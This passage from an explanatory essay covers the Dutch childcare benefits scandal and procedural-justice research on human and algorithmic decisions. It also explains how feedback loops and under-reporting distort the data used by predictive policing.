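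For eight years, an official who reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small gap was following the law as the country's highest administrative court interpreted it. The Robodebt officials' own lawyers had warned them, whereas a worried Dutch official could have looked up the rulings and found reassurance. Since October 2019, the same decision has counted as an error. The scandal is therefore a case of *locally correct* decisions causing harm only if "correct" means correct by the standard then in force, and that standard was a large part of what went wrong.

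### What was never defensible

Some of what the office did was wrong under either reading of the benefit law. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million because the office had processed nationality data without a legal basis. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the office used applicants' nationality for an indicator in its risk-classification model. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), it also still held records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities in May 2018, though it should have deleted them in 2014. The regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

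The tax office received a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist of suspected tax fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

Individual parents have won discrimination cases too. By the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints. It found indirect racial discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and no prohibited distinction in three, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Parents who complain are not a random sample, so the figures don't measure how common discrimination was across the scheme, but they do confirm that it happened.

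The office also cut off payments to 232 families without warning during one fraud investigation. In 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had acted carelessly and broken its own rules on suspending payments. The Council gave up the all-or-nothing reading two years later.

A lawful and unbiased selection would have spared parents the discrimination, but those it selected would still have faced the same all-or-nothing demand.

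### Why one rule for everyone changes the total

A system that makes fewer mistakes than human officials may still not be an improvement, because the number of people harmed also depends on whether the mistakes happen together.

Suppose 40,000 families have small gaps in their records, and each has a 10% chance of an unjust decision. If officials decide each case separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they will wrong about 4,000 families, and the total will rarely fall outside the range of 3,880 to 4,120. If the office instead applies one reading of the law to everyone, and that reading has a 10% chance of being unjust, the average is still 4,000, but there is a 90% chance that the office wrongs nobody and a 10% chance that it wrongs all 40,000.

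This is *correlated harm*. If N is the number of families, q the chance of an unjust decision and ρ the correlation between the decisions on any two families, then:

variance of the total = Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation in the example is 60 families if the decisions are uncorrelated, about 1,200 if the correlation is only 0.01, and 12,000 if they all share a single rule. A small common influence on many decisions therefore matters far more than it would seem from any one file.

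As with repeated fraud screening, the harm can also fall on the same family repeatedly. If mistakes were independent, they would hit one family eight years in a row only once in a hundred million times. Under a shared rule, a family that makes the same small mistake every year gets the same demand every year.

Scattered mistakes are also easier to notice, because when two similar families get different answers, one of them has an obvious complaint. Under the all-or-nothing rule, everyone with a gap got the same answer, so a judge who compared a new case with earlier ones would have found nothing unusual. The Council valued the strict reading partly because it treated people equally.

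No one was in a good position to see the whole problem, either. The Council ruled on about 1,000 reductions to zero between 2008 and 2020, while the government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The two groups don't match exactly, but the Council clearly saw only a small part of the problem. The legislature had also split the work between administrative judges, who decided whether a parent owed the money, and civil judges, who dealt with how the office collected it. When administrative judges asked about hardship, the office's representatives told them that parents who had not acted deliberately or with gross negligence could pay in 24 affordable instalments, after which the office would not pursue the rest. But the office left out some of the parents' other debts when it calculated what they could afford.

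That explains less of the delay after 2016 and 2017, when the national ombudsman and a government advisory council publicly warned about the effects on families. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Council kept approving the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known.

Automation probably contributed less to this harm than the scandal's reputation as an algorithmic disaster suggests. Clerks who share a manual can also harm many people in the same way, and in this case officials and judges chose the strict interpretation and kept it. Automation makes it easier to apply a rule to everyone, and it can remove the clerk who might have excused a missing €190. The judges in Rotterdam show the value of such discretion, although the higher court overrode it.

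One advantage of uniform enforcement is that a single correction can stop the harm everywhere. The two rulings in 2019 ended the old practice for new cases, which would have been much harder if the harm had come from thousands of unrelated mistakes. Repairing the harm already done has not been as simple.

### The cost of putting it right

A parliamentary committee published its report *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By the end of 2025, about 69,600 people had applied for compensation, and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000. Roughly six in ten have received that minimum, and the average award so far is about €40,400. These payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to official answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

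The whole repair operation will cost far more, with a budget of €11.3 billion in early 2026, nearly four times what the state spent on the childcare benefit in 2019. That is about €258,000 per recognised parent, although the budget also covers debt relief, further damages, payments to children and former partners, and a staff of almost 1,900. By the end of 2025, the government had identified more than 122,000 children who might qualify for payments.

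The operation has also made many doubtful decisions. Its initial quick check did not identify about 14,740 people who were later recognised as victims, a third of all recognised victims. Parents and others have filed nearly 20,000 objections, and officials have accepted, at least in part, 37% of those they have ruled on.

Officials had completed nearly all the main assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of these claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

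The November ruling on the children may increase what the state has to pay, although the judges stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every child affected. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) contains the questions three members of parliament put to the government about the ruling in early December.

### Did people stop trusting the state, or stop claiming?

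The Council of State wrote in 2021 that it would have to work hard to restore trust in administrative justice. It assumed that the affair had damaged that trust, which is likely, but national opinion polls would be weak evidence of how much. The government fell during the pandemic, when the state was also in conflict with citizens over gas extraction in Groningen and nitrogen pollution, and any of these could have contributed to a fall in trust after 2021.

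The affair may also have discouraged eligible people from claiming benefits. Monthly payments are still advances, as the government acknowledged in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), so a family that accepts one risks having to pay it back. Anyone who had followed the news would have good reason to worry about that.

Dutch households have not generally abandoned the system. More than six million relied on benefits of this kind in 2025. But a count of recipients doesn't measure how many eligible people didn't claim. Fear of repayment is a reasonable hypothesis for why they didn't, but they may have had other reasons, such as not knowing about a benefit or finding the form too much trouble. These figures neither confirm the hypothesis nor rule it out.

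The compensation scheme provides more direct evidence of people giving up. After the quick check went against them, 5,286 applicants declined a full assessment. Roughly four in ten of those who continued after the same result turned out to be victims. If the people who gave up had equally strong cases, about 2,000 of them missed out on at least €30,000 each. The true number is probably lower, since people with weak claims had the most reason to stop. The figures also don't show why people stopped, and some may have been tired of dealing with the state while others may have agreed with the office.

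The risk-classification model might allow a better test. If officials checked applicants above a certain score, families just above that line would have been much like families just below it, apart from the check. A researcher with the old scores could compare how many benefits the two groups later claimed while eligible. If the families above the line claimed fewer, the check would be the most likely cause.

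## How people judge a decision procedure apart from its result

*Procedural justice* is the fairness of how an authority makes a decision, as opposed to the fairness of what it decides. For example, a family that officials check, clear and pay in full receives the same amount as a family they never check. If the checked family is angrier afterwards, or slower to claim the next benefit, the amount can't be the reason. The best-known theory of the effects of procedural justice is Tyler's, which grew out of research on police and courts.

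### Tyler's theory

Tyler (2003), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, acknowledges that police can and often do compel obedience by threatening or using force, but his theory is about the obedience they get without it. In Trinkner's (2019) version, how officers behave affects whether people judge that behaviour fair, which affects whether they see the police as legitimate, which in turn affects whether they obey the law.

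Fair treatment has four parts. Suppose a benefits investigator phones a claimant about an unexplained deposit. She gives him *voice* if she hears his explanation before deciding. She is *neutral* if she would ask anyone with such a deposit the same questions. She shows *respect* if she doesn't talk to him as though he were a thief, and *trustworthy motives* if he can tell that she wants to get his case right. Treating him this way need not change her decision, because it doesn't affect whether the deposit was undeclared income.

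People seem to care most about the decision-maker's motives. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues write in *Artificial fairness?* (2021) that people who are treated fairly conclude that the decision-maker is at least trying to do the right thing and has their interests in mind, which softens the effect of a bad result. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* reports that belief in the courts' legitimacy depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about the public, and less on whether they thought the courts let them speak and decided impartially.

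That ranking is awkward for automated systems. Software can apply one rule to everyone without fatigue or personal dislike, so neutrality is the easiest part for it to provide, as long as its designers have dealt with the kind of bias that Amsterdam found. It is much harder to believe that software is concerned about anyone.

Tyler (2015) claims that legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as effectively as fear of punishment does. If so, a fraud department might gain more by improving its phone calls than by improving its model.

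### The trouble with surveys

Dozens of studies have found that people who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate and to obey the law. *Procedural Justice in Policing*, a review, lists similar findings from Australia, China, England, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea.

Most of these studies measured everything in a single survey. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that such evidence can't establish causation. Someone who already regards the police as legitimate may see the same traffic stop as fairer than someone who doesn't. Or people who obey the law may see the police as both fairer and more legitimate. In *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) also consider whether some lasting trait of a person produces both beliefs.

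This last possibility could create a large correlation by itself. Imagine that officers stop 1,000 people and treat them all identically. Half grew up in families that liked the police. Of these, 80% call the stop fair and 80% call the police legitimate. In the other half, both figures are 40%. Even if neither answer influences the other, 67% of those who call the stop fair will also call the police legitimate, compared with 50% of those who call it unfair. Differences in treatment cannot explain this gap of 17 percentage points, because there were none.

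(The dispute is an old one. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* traces it to an argument in 1989–91 over whether Americans accept unpopular Supreme Court rulings because they think the court's procedures are fair. Neither side had conclusive evidence about causes.)

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer research and reached much the same conclusion about crime. But they found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves citizens' views of the police. They remain most sceptical about crimes against people and property that are wrong in themselves. That seems reasonable, because most people have reasons not to assault anyone that are unrelated to their opinion of the police. The doubt may apply less to duties like reporting a change of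 income on time, which people do mainly because a rule requires it.

One reply to the critics is to run experiments. Posch reanalysed a randomised trial of police encounters in Scotland and ran several online experiments. He used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. The results supported the central role of procedural justice. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it still depends on assumptions, including that nothing else influences both how fair an officer's behaviour feels and whether people believe the police are legitimate. Randomising the officer's behaviour doesn't rule this out, because researchers can't directly randomise how fair it feels.

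Another reply is that fair treatment doesn't need to reduce crime to be worthwhile. University of Chicago Urban Labs says in a memo that a democratic police force can treat the public's willing cooperation as a goal in itself. Nagin and Telep agree that fair treatment has social value of its own, though they want evidence of the benefits.

*The Limits of Procedural Justice* raises a moral objection as well as a causal one. If researchers find tactics that help police gain compliance, those tactics still need moral and legal scrutiny. For instance, a courteous officer might persuade people to accept searches they were entitled to refuse. This would make the officer seem more legitimate without making the searches any more justified.

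### A trial at crime hot spots

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested the theory on 120 high-crime residential street segments, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly split the segments into two groups. They also matched 28 patrol officers in pairs by background and experience, then randomly assigned one of each pair to a five-day course in procedural justice and the other to a half-day on hot-spot policing. For nine months, the officers who took the five-day course patrolled one group of streets and the others patrolled the second group.

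Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. Interviewers surveyed residents before and after. The table gives the results for each link in Tyler's chain. Effects on behaviour and opinion are in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Link in the chain | Difference on the trained officers' streets | Statistically significant? |
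|---|---|---|
| Officers behave more fairly | +0.39 | Yes |
| Residents see the police as procedurally fair | +0.10 | No |
| Residents see the police as legitimate | −0.11 on their street, +0.11 citywide | No |
| Recorded crime incidents | 14% lower | Yes |
| Residents' calls about crime | 9% lower | No |

The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Residents of their streets became less likely than residents of the other streets to say that police harassed people (an effect of 0.47) or used too much force (0.34).

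Officers behaved better and recorded crime fell, but residents didn't come to see the police as more legitimate. This is odd for the theory, which treats legitimacy as the link between police behavior and crime. If the fall in crime was real, greater legitimacy probably didn't cause it, at least as the survey measured legitimacy. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support the overall process model.

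The fall in crime is uncertain. An incident enters the records only when an officer writes a report, so officers who make fewer arrests may just be recording fewer incidents. The researchers point out that the effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers already made few arrests, which counts against this explanation. But residents' calls, which don't depend on officers' reports, did not fall significantly.

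The trial weakens the theory but does not refute it. Residents did not rate the police as more procedurally fair in general, so the trial couldn't show how such a change would have affected legitimacy. It is mostly evidence against the idea that training a few officers will change what a neighbourhood believes. Trained officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of the police time on their streets, and untrained colleagues still answered emergency calls there. The surveys also covered ordinary residents, many of whom may never have met a trained officer.

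The surveys could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers calculated that the trial could detect effects of about 0.2, but the results look noisier than that calculation implies. The effect on perceived force was 0.34, yet it would have narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test. Judging by these figures, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.3 in legitimacy.

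Residents did notice bad behaviour becoming rarer. The largest change in the officers' conduct was a drop in disrespect, and the largest change in residents' opinions was about harassment. Perhaps people notice an insult more readily than a courtesy. If so, an agency could reduce grievances fairly quickly by removing the most humiliating parts of a process, while belief in its right to run the process would change slowly or not at all.

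### When a machine makes the same decision

Experiments can hold a decision fixed and change only who people are told made it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed participants profiles of loan applicants with assessments of whether each applicant would repay. All participants saw the same assessments, including the same mistakes, but some were told that a statistical model had made the assessments and others that a human analyst had.

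Participants judged the model's version less fair, less interpretable and less accurate than the human's. The gap appeared after they saw a single mistake and widened when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased model.

Since the two versions were equally accurate, the judgement about accuracy was wrong. The judgement about fairness is harder to dismiss, because someone might reasonably think that a lender owes an applicant a human being who can answer for the decision. Either way, an agency that replaces its caseworkers with an equally accurate model should not expect an equally good reception. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can also meet every formal fairness criterion its designers chose and still seem unjust, because such criteria tend to leave out respectful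 treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. The paper proposes a framework but does not yet have data to support it.

In policing, whether people prefer a human to an algorithm depends on the decision. Hobson and colleagues gave 642 people in the UK a short story in which either a sergeant decided whether to stop and search some men or an inspector decided whether to send more officers to a crime hot spot. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm, and the decision either worked or didn't.

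For the stop and search, participants trusted the algorithm and the officer's experience equally. For the hot spot, they trusted the algorithm much less, by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. According to the paper's abstract, people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the results show no overall difference in fairness. Participants thought the algorithm was slightly fairer in the stop and search and less fair at the hot spot. The researchers suggest that the British public knows about racial disparities in stop and search and so may be more willing to let an algorithm decide, but they did not test this.

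Success raised trust in the officer and the algorithm by about the same amount. Hobson and colleagues had expected people to forgive an officer's failure more readily than a machine's, because one can credit a person with good intentions, but they found no sign of this. Good results also earned some acceptance by themselves, since participants who read about an algorithm succeeding were more willing to support police algorithms generally.

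The institution behind the tool also matters. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed about 4,200 Americans in late 2021 and early 2022. Each read that either the local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool that would predict where crime was likely to occur or review cases for officer misconduct. Some also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

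Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and were more willing to give the sheriff their data or pay extra taxes for the sheriff's plan. Politics may explain much of this, since Republicans trusted the sheriff far more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. Still, average support was slightly below neutral for both plans, at 2.84 for the sheriff's and 2.76 for the FBI's.

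On average, it made no difference whether the tool was aimed at the public or at the police. Republicans leaned towards using it to predict crime and Democrats towards using it to catch police misconduct. Black respondents showed somewhat less relative support for crime prediction but did not differ on trust, taxes or sharing data.

Respondents gave an agency that admitted it lacked the expertise to use the tool as much support and trust as one that said nothing. This is the least reassuring result, because competence is surely relevant to whether an agency should have such a tool. Perceived legitimacy seems a poor guide to normative legitimacy here.

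### Whether an appeal makes up for a bad result

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, compared the effects of results and procedures more directly. They ran nine surveys with about 4,200 American online workers, each of whom rated 20 to 30 short descriptions of a company's decision. In these descriptions, a program might choose someone's advertisements or songs, take down a video, reject a job applicant or pay an insurance claim. Respondents used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

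The descriptions varied in whether the result was good or bad for the person, what information the program had used, and what safeguard the company offered. These were the average ratings:

| Decision | No safeguard mentioned | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 33 | 36 |
| Bad result | −4 | 18 |
| Good result, program used race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad result, program used race | −44 | −33 |

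An appeal made almost no difference after a good result, which is unsurprising because people who have been hired have little reason to appeal. After a bad result, it added 22 points, closing about half the gap between bad and good results. This roughly matches Tyler's theory, except that the procedure only partly made up for the bad result.

In the survey that varied both results and safeguards, an appeal scored about 8 points higher than a notice that a computer had made the decision, averaged over good and bad results. An independent audit scored 3 points higher than the notice, a human overseer made no clear difference, and an impact assessment scored nearly 5 points lower. Companies and regulators often favour notices and impact assessments, but neither gives the person a way to change the decision.

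The bottom half of the table shows that even the best safeguard has limits. An appeal raised the ratings of decisions that used race by about 10 points but left them well below zero. People also rated a favourable decision that used race (−34) far below an unfavourable one that, as far as they knew, didn't (−4). The reasons for a decision can therefore matter more to people than its result or the chance to challenge it. Engineers who add a predictive but offensive input to a model and offer an appeal to compensate are probably making a bad trade.

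Respondents knew that a review board would hear an appeal, but not whether it ever reversed a decision. The Dutch parents could appeal to two levels of court, and for years the higher one upheld the all-or-nothing rule. An appeal like that might raise perceived legitimacy at first, but it would not amount to contestation. People would presumably realize this once enough of them had lost.

### What explanations do

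Explaining a decision takes less work than hearing an appeal, and it seems to raise trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 participants, some people saw an explanation of the procedure, some the rationale for the recommendation, and some both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, examined explanations that told people what to do to get the outcome they wanted. The overall conclusion was that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because people can see that the government is making an effort.

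Effort is a fair sign of good motives, so this fits Tyler's theory well. But if the content of the explanation hardly matters, people may trust a bad recommendation as readily as a good one.

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested whether people showed *appropriate trust*, which on one of their measures means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience, all playing an officer who decides where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read notes, picked a location, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. Some got no explanation of the assistant's choice, and others got one in text, pictures or both.

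No form of explanation produced more appropriate trust. Among the retired officers, those who saw text and pictures together reported more trust than the rest but did not make better decisions. With 12 officers split between four conditions, this is weak evidence at best. Twelve of the lay participants said they went along with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow.

The design made it hard for explanations to succeed. Nobody can know where crime would have occurred, so the researchers decided in advance when the assistant was right. They made it right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data, so learning how good its data were couldn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the explanations also failed on a second measure, whether people chose the assistant when it was at least as trustworthy as they were.

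The two papers don't contradict each other. The Dutch police experiments measured how much members of the public trusted a recommendation they received. Mehrotra and colleagues had people act as officers and measured whether they trusted the right recommendations.

A good explanation would help the person affected accept a correct decision or contest a wrong one. If Robodebt's letters had set out the averaging fortnight by fortnight, the student in the earlier example could have seen at once what was wrong with her debt. A letter saying the department had carefully compared two sets of official records might have sounded reassuring but would have helped her much less. An agency that tests its letters only by whether they increase trust could easily choose the second letter.

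### What imaginary decisions can show

Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary decisions. The researcher controls the whole text, so when two randomly assigned groups read versions that differ only in one sentence about an appeal, that sentence must explain any systematic difference in their ratings. This avoids the problem of reverse causation found in the surveys on policing.

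But participants who rated insurance decisions were not rating decisions about their own claims. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that fictional scenarios can't fully replicate real police decisions, and that their online volunteers don't represent the general population. Schiff and colleagues also warn about the limits of hypothetical scenarios, which they used partly for ethical reasons. None of these studies specifically sampled people waiting for a benefit or living on a heavily patrolled street.

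It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Vignettes may exaggerate the importance of procedure, because someone who needs the money for rent may care much more about the result than a spectator does. They may also understate it, because readers of a vignette learn what the program used and how things turned out, whereas a real claimant usually knows little more than how the agency has treated her. Hobson and colleagues point out that people dealing with the police rarely see what happens to others, and may infer from their own treatment whether the police are fair overall. Someone in that position has more reason to rely on the procedure than a reader who has all the facts.

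Vignettes also measure what people say when asked. Moving a slider to −44 has no consequences for the participant, so a low rating doesn't show that anyone would withdraw. Even the questions about behaviour, such as Schiff and colleagues' question about sharing personal data, measure only what people expect to do. Studies of social media users whose own posts a platform has removed come closer to real decisions.

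Agencies could run much better tests themselves. For instance, the DWP could randomly vary whether the first message in its Targeted Case Reviews gives a reason for the review or names a person to call, then compare how many claimants with correct claims drop out before the review ends.

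## How distrust of police reaches the data that predictive policing uses

Police learn about most crime from the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and officers on the scene about 6%. A force that people distrust may therefore receive fewer reports, leaving gaps in the records that crime-forecasting software uses.

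### Predicting places and predicting people

*Place-based* prediction tells officers where to patrol. PredPol, for years one of the best-known American products, divides a city into squares 500 feet across and estimates the risk of crime in each for every shift. It uses only the type, time and location of past crimes, as Jabri (2023) explains in *Algorithmic Policing*. For one square:

risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

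Here μ is the square's long-run level of crime. Each past crime adds a temporary amount that fades at the rate ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri studied, officers' maps showed the 24 riskiest squares in each district each shift, and the department told officers to patrol them between calls.

PredPol has said that it leaves out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations, but other systems use more kinds of data. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) mentions a model in Shreveport, Louisiana, that counted juvenile arrests and residents on probation, and a product called HunchLab that included the phases of the moon.

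*Person-based* prediction ranks individuals by their risk of committing violence or suffering it, mostly from police records about them and the people they know.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents by how they get into the records. Officers come across *discovered* incidents on patrol, and residents phone in *reported* ones. Officers can only discover crime in the places they visit, so a system that directs patrols and learns from what they discover is partly learning from its own instructions.

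### How patrols can justify more patrols

Ensign and colleagues model this with one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for district A and another for district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. The officer should divide patrols evenly between them, but A's long-run share can settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Early discoveries of crime in one district lead to more patrols there, and no one can tell from the records that the other district has just as much crime.

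Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols should be proportional to crime, B should get about 52% of them. In the model, it eventually gets all of them. When B's share of the balls is x, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is always a little more than x. When B has 50% of the balls, its chance of getting the next one is 52.4%, and when it has 70%, its chance is 72%. B's share therefore keeps rising and can settle only at 100%.

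Every record in this urn is true, because the officer did find each crime, but together the records give a badly wrong picture of where crime happens.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, a rough calculation that ignores chance shows B reaching two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 more crimes are recorded. The drift is faster if crime rates differ more or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a recent period. Ensign and colleagues simulated a system with both features, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crime incidents a day in two parts of Oakland. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the first area 57% of the time, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending all of them there.

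The researchers correct for this by discarding discovered crimes more often in places that officers visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. That gives 90 recorded crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, it has nine from each and can see that the districts are equally dangerous. In simulations with this correction, both the urn and PredPol's model gave roughly the right answer, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

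The correction discards 82 of the 100 records in this example. It also works only if the department knows how its patrols were distributed, and the jurisdiction in Jabri's study did not record where its cars went. Most importantly, the correction assumes that both discovered and reported crimes track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption, and that their solution might fail if the assumption is false.

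### What happens when residents stop reporting

Reports from residents arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby, so they weaken the loop. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two districts, weighting discovered and reported crimes equally. The right answer is still 52.4%.

| What goes into the records | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| Only crimes that officers discover | 100% |
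| Discovered and reported crimes, with full reporting in both districts | 53.6% |
| The same, but half of B's victims stop reporting | 37.0% |

With full reporting, the error is only about one percentage point. But if half of B's victims stop reporting crimes, the district with more crime gets well under half of the patrols. The correction can't make up for the missing reports because it adjusts only the data on crimes that officers discover. In the simulations, PredPol's own model did worse than the urn model and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

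Distrust can therefore work against the feedback loop in the urn model. A neighbourhood gets more patrols when officers discover crime there, but fewer when residents don't report it. It could easily suffer from both problems, with officers who are quick to stop its drivers and slow to investigate its robberies.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated the effect of victims not reporting crimes, using survey data from Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce had asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who had reported ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. The researchers generated six years of simulated crimes to match the survey, deleted those that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 hot spots from a grid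 of one-kilometre squares.

The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims and the lowest reporting rate, and the model gave it only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 26% too many hot spots. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate only partly fixes this. When Akpinar and colleagues tried it, most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares. The adjustment raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor, even though many more crimes go unreported in some squares than in others. A better adjustment would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of tiny areas.

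The simulation shows how unequal reporting affects predictions, whatever the cause. In Bogotá, the cause may not have been distrust. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and the researchers suspect that its victims reported less partly because more of its crime was burglary and theft. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) also warns that an unusual reporting pattern does not prove that crimes are missing from the data.

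Greater trust in police can also distort the data. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Charlotte Gill of George Mason University said that residents may report more crime when they and the police work together, which can make a successful programme look like a failure. If predictive software were trained on those reports, the rise in trust would appear in its data as a rise in crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates policies for Bolivia, counts actual and reported crime separately for this reason, but it assumes, rather than tests, that trust affects reporting.

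### Does police conduct reduce reporting?

The evidence is mixed on whether distrust of the police stops people from calling them. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report depended more on whether they thought the police were just and legitimate than on whether they thought them effective. In a 2006 survey by Bobo and Thompson, only 35% of black respondents expected the police to take a burglary complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents, but 93% of black and 90% of white respondents said they would call. Akpinar and colleagues mention an American study in which black victims of black assailants were the most likely to report an assault, at 44%, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings.

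*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, by Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, examines 911 calls in Milwaukee before and after news of a police beating. In October 2004, white police officers severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005. The researchers compared weekly 911 calls about crime in 596 neighbourhoods before and after that date, controlling for recorded crime. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than expected over more than a year, and that over half of the loss came from black neighbourhoods. Residents made about 110,000 calls in all, according to Amanda Seligman of Marquette University, so the loss would be about 17% of the expected total.

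In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Michael Zoorob showed that the reported drop in 911 calls depended on a single outlier, the final week of data, 47 weeks after the police brutality story. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on total calls or calls about violence. He also found no drop when he used methods that focused on the weeks around the story, and the raw number of calls was stable.

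One week could matter so much because Desmond and colleagues had fitted a curve to the period after the story, and a point at the end of such a curve can change its shape a lot. Their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), discusses the role of temperature and season. Seasonality is a real difficulty because calls peak in summer and the main analysis had only eleven months of data from before the story, too few to separate a seasonal swing from a trend. But it affects the original estimate too. The Milwaukee data are weak evidence that publicity about police violence reduces reporting.

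The evidence from 2020 is stronger. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025) compared 911 calls with gunshots detected by acoustic sensors, which keep counting even when residents stop calling. After a police officer murdered George Floyd, gunshots rose sharply in 13 major American cities while calls fell. Suppose gunshots in a neighbourhood rise from 100 a month to 150, while calls about them fall from 50 to 45. A system that learned from the calls would record a 10% fall in gunfire when it had actually risen by 50%.

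The drop in calls per gunshot appeared in both white and non-white neighbourhoods and outlasted the protests, and police did not become much slower to respond. The pandemic also began that year, and people who hear gunfire every night may stop phoning about each shot, so this ratio does not measure trust alone. But national survey data show that victims became less likely to report crimes, which Ang and colleagues attribute to fear of police harassment.

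These studies concern beatings and killings, so research on ordinary police contact is more relevant to a correct decision about where to send a patrol. Akpinar and colleagues cite Slocum (2017), which found that people were less likely to report crimes if police had previously initiated contact with them, particularly if they were African American or poor. If predictive software leads to more stops, it could reduce reporting even if every stop is lawful.

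### Avoiding hospitals, banks and schools

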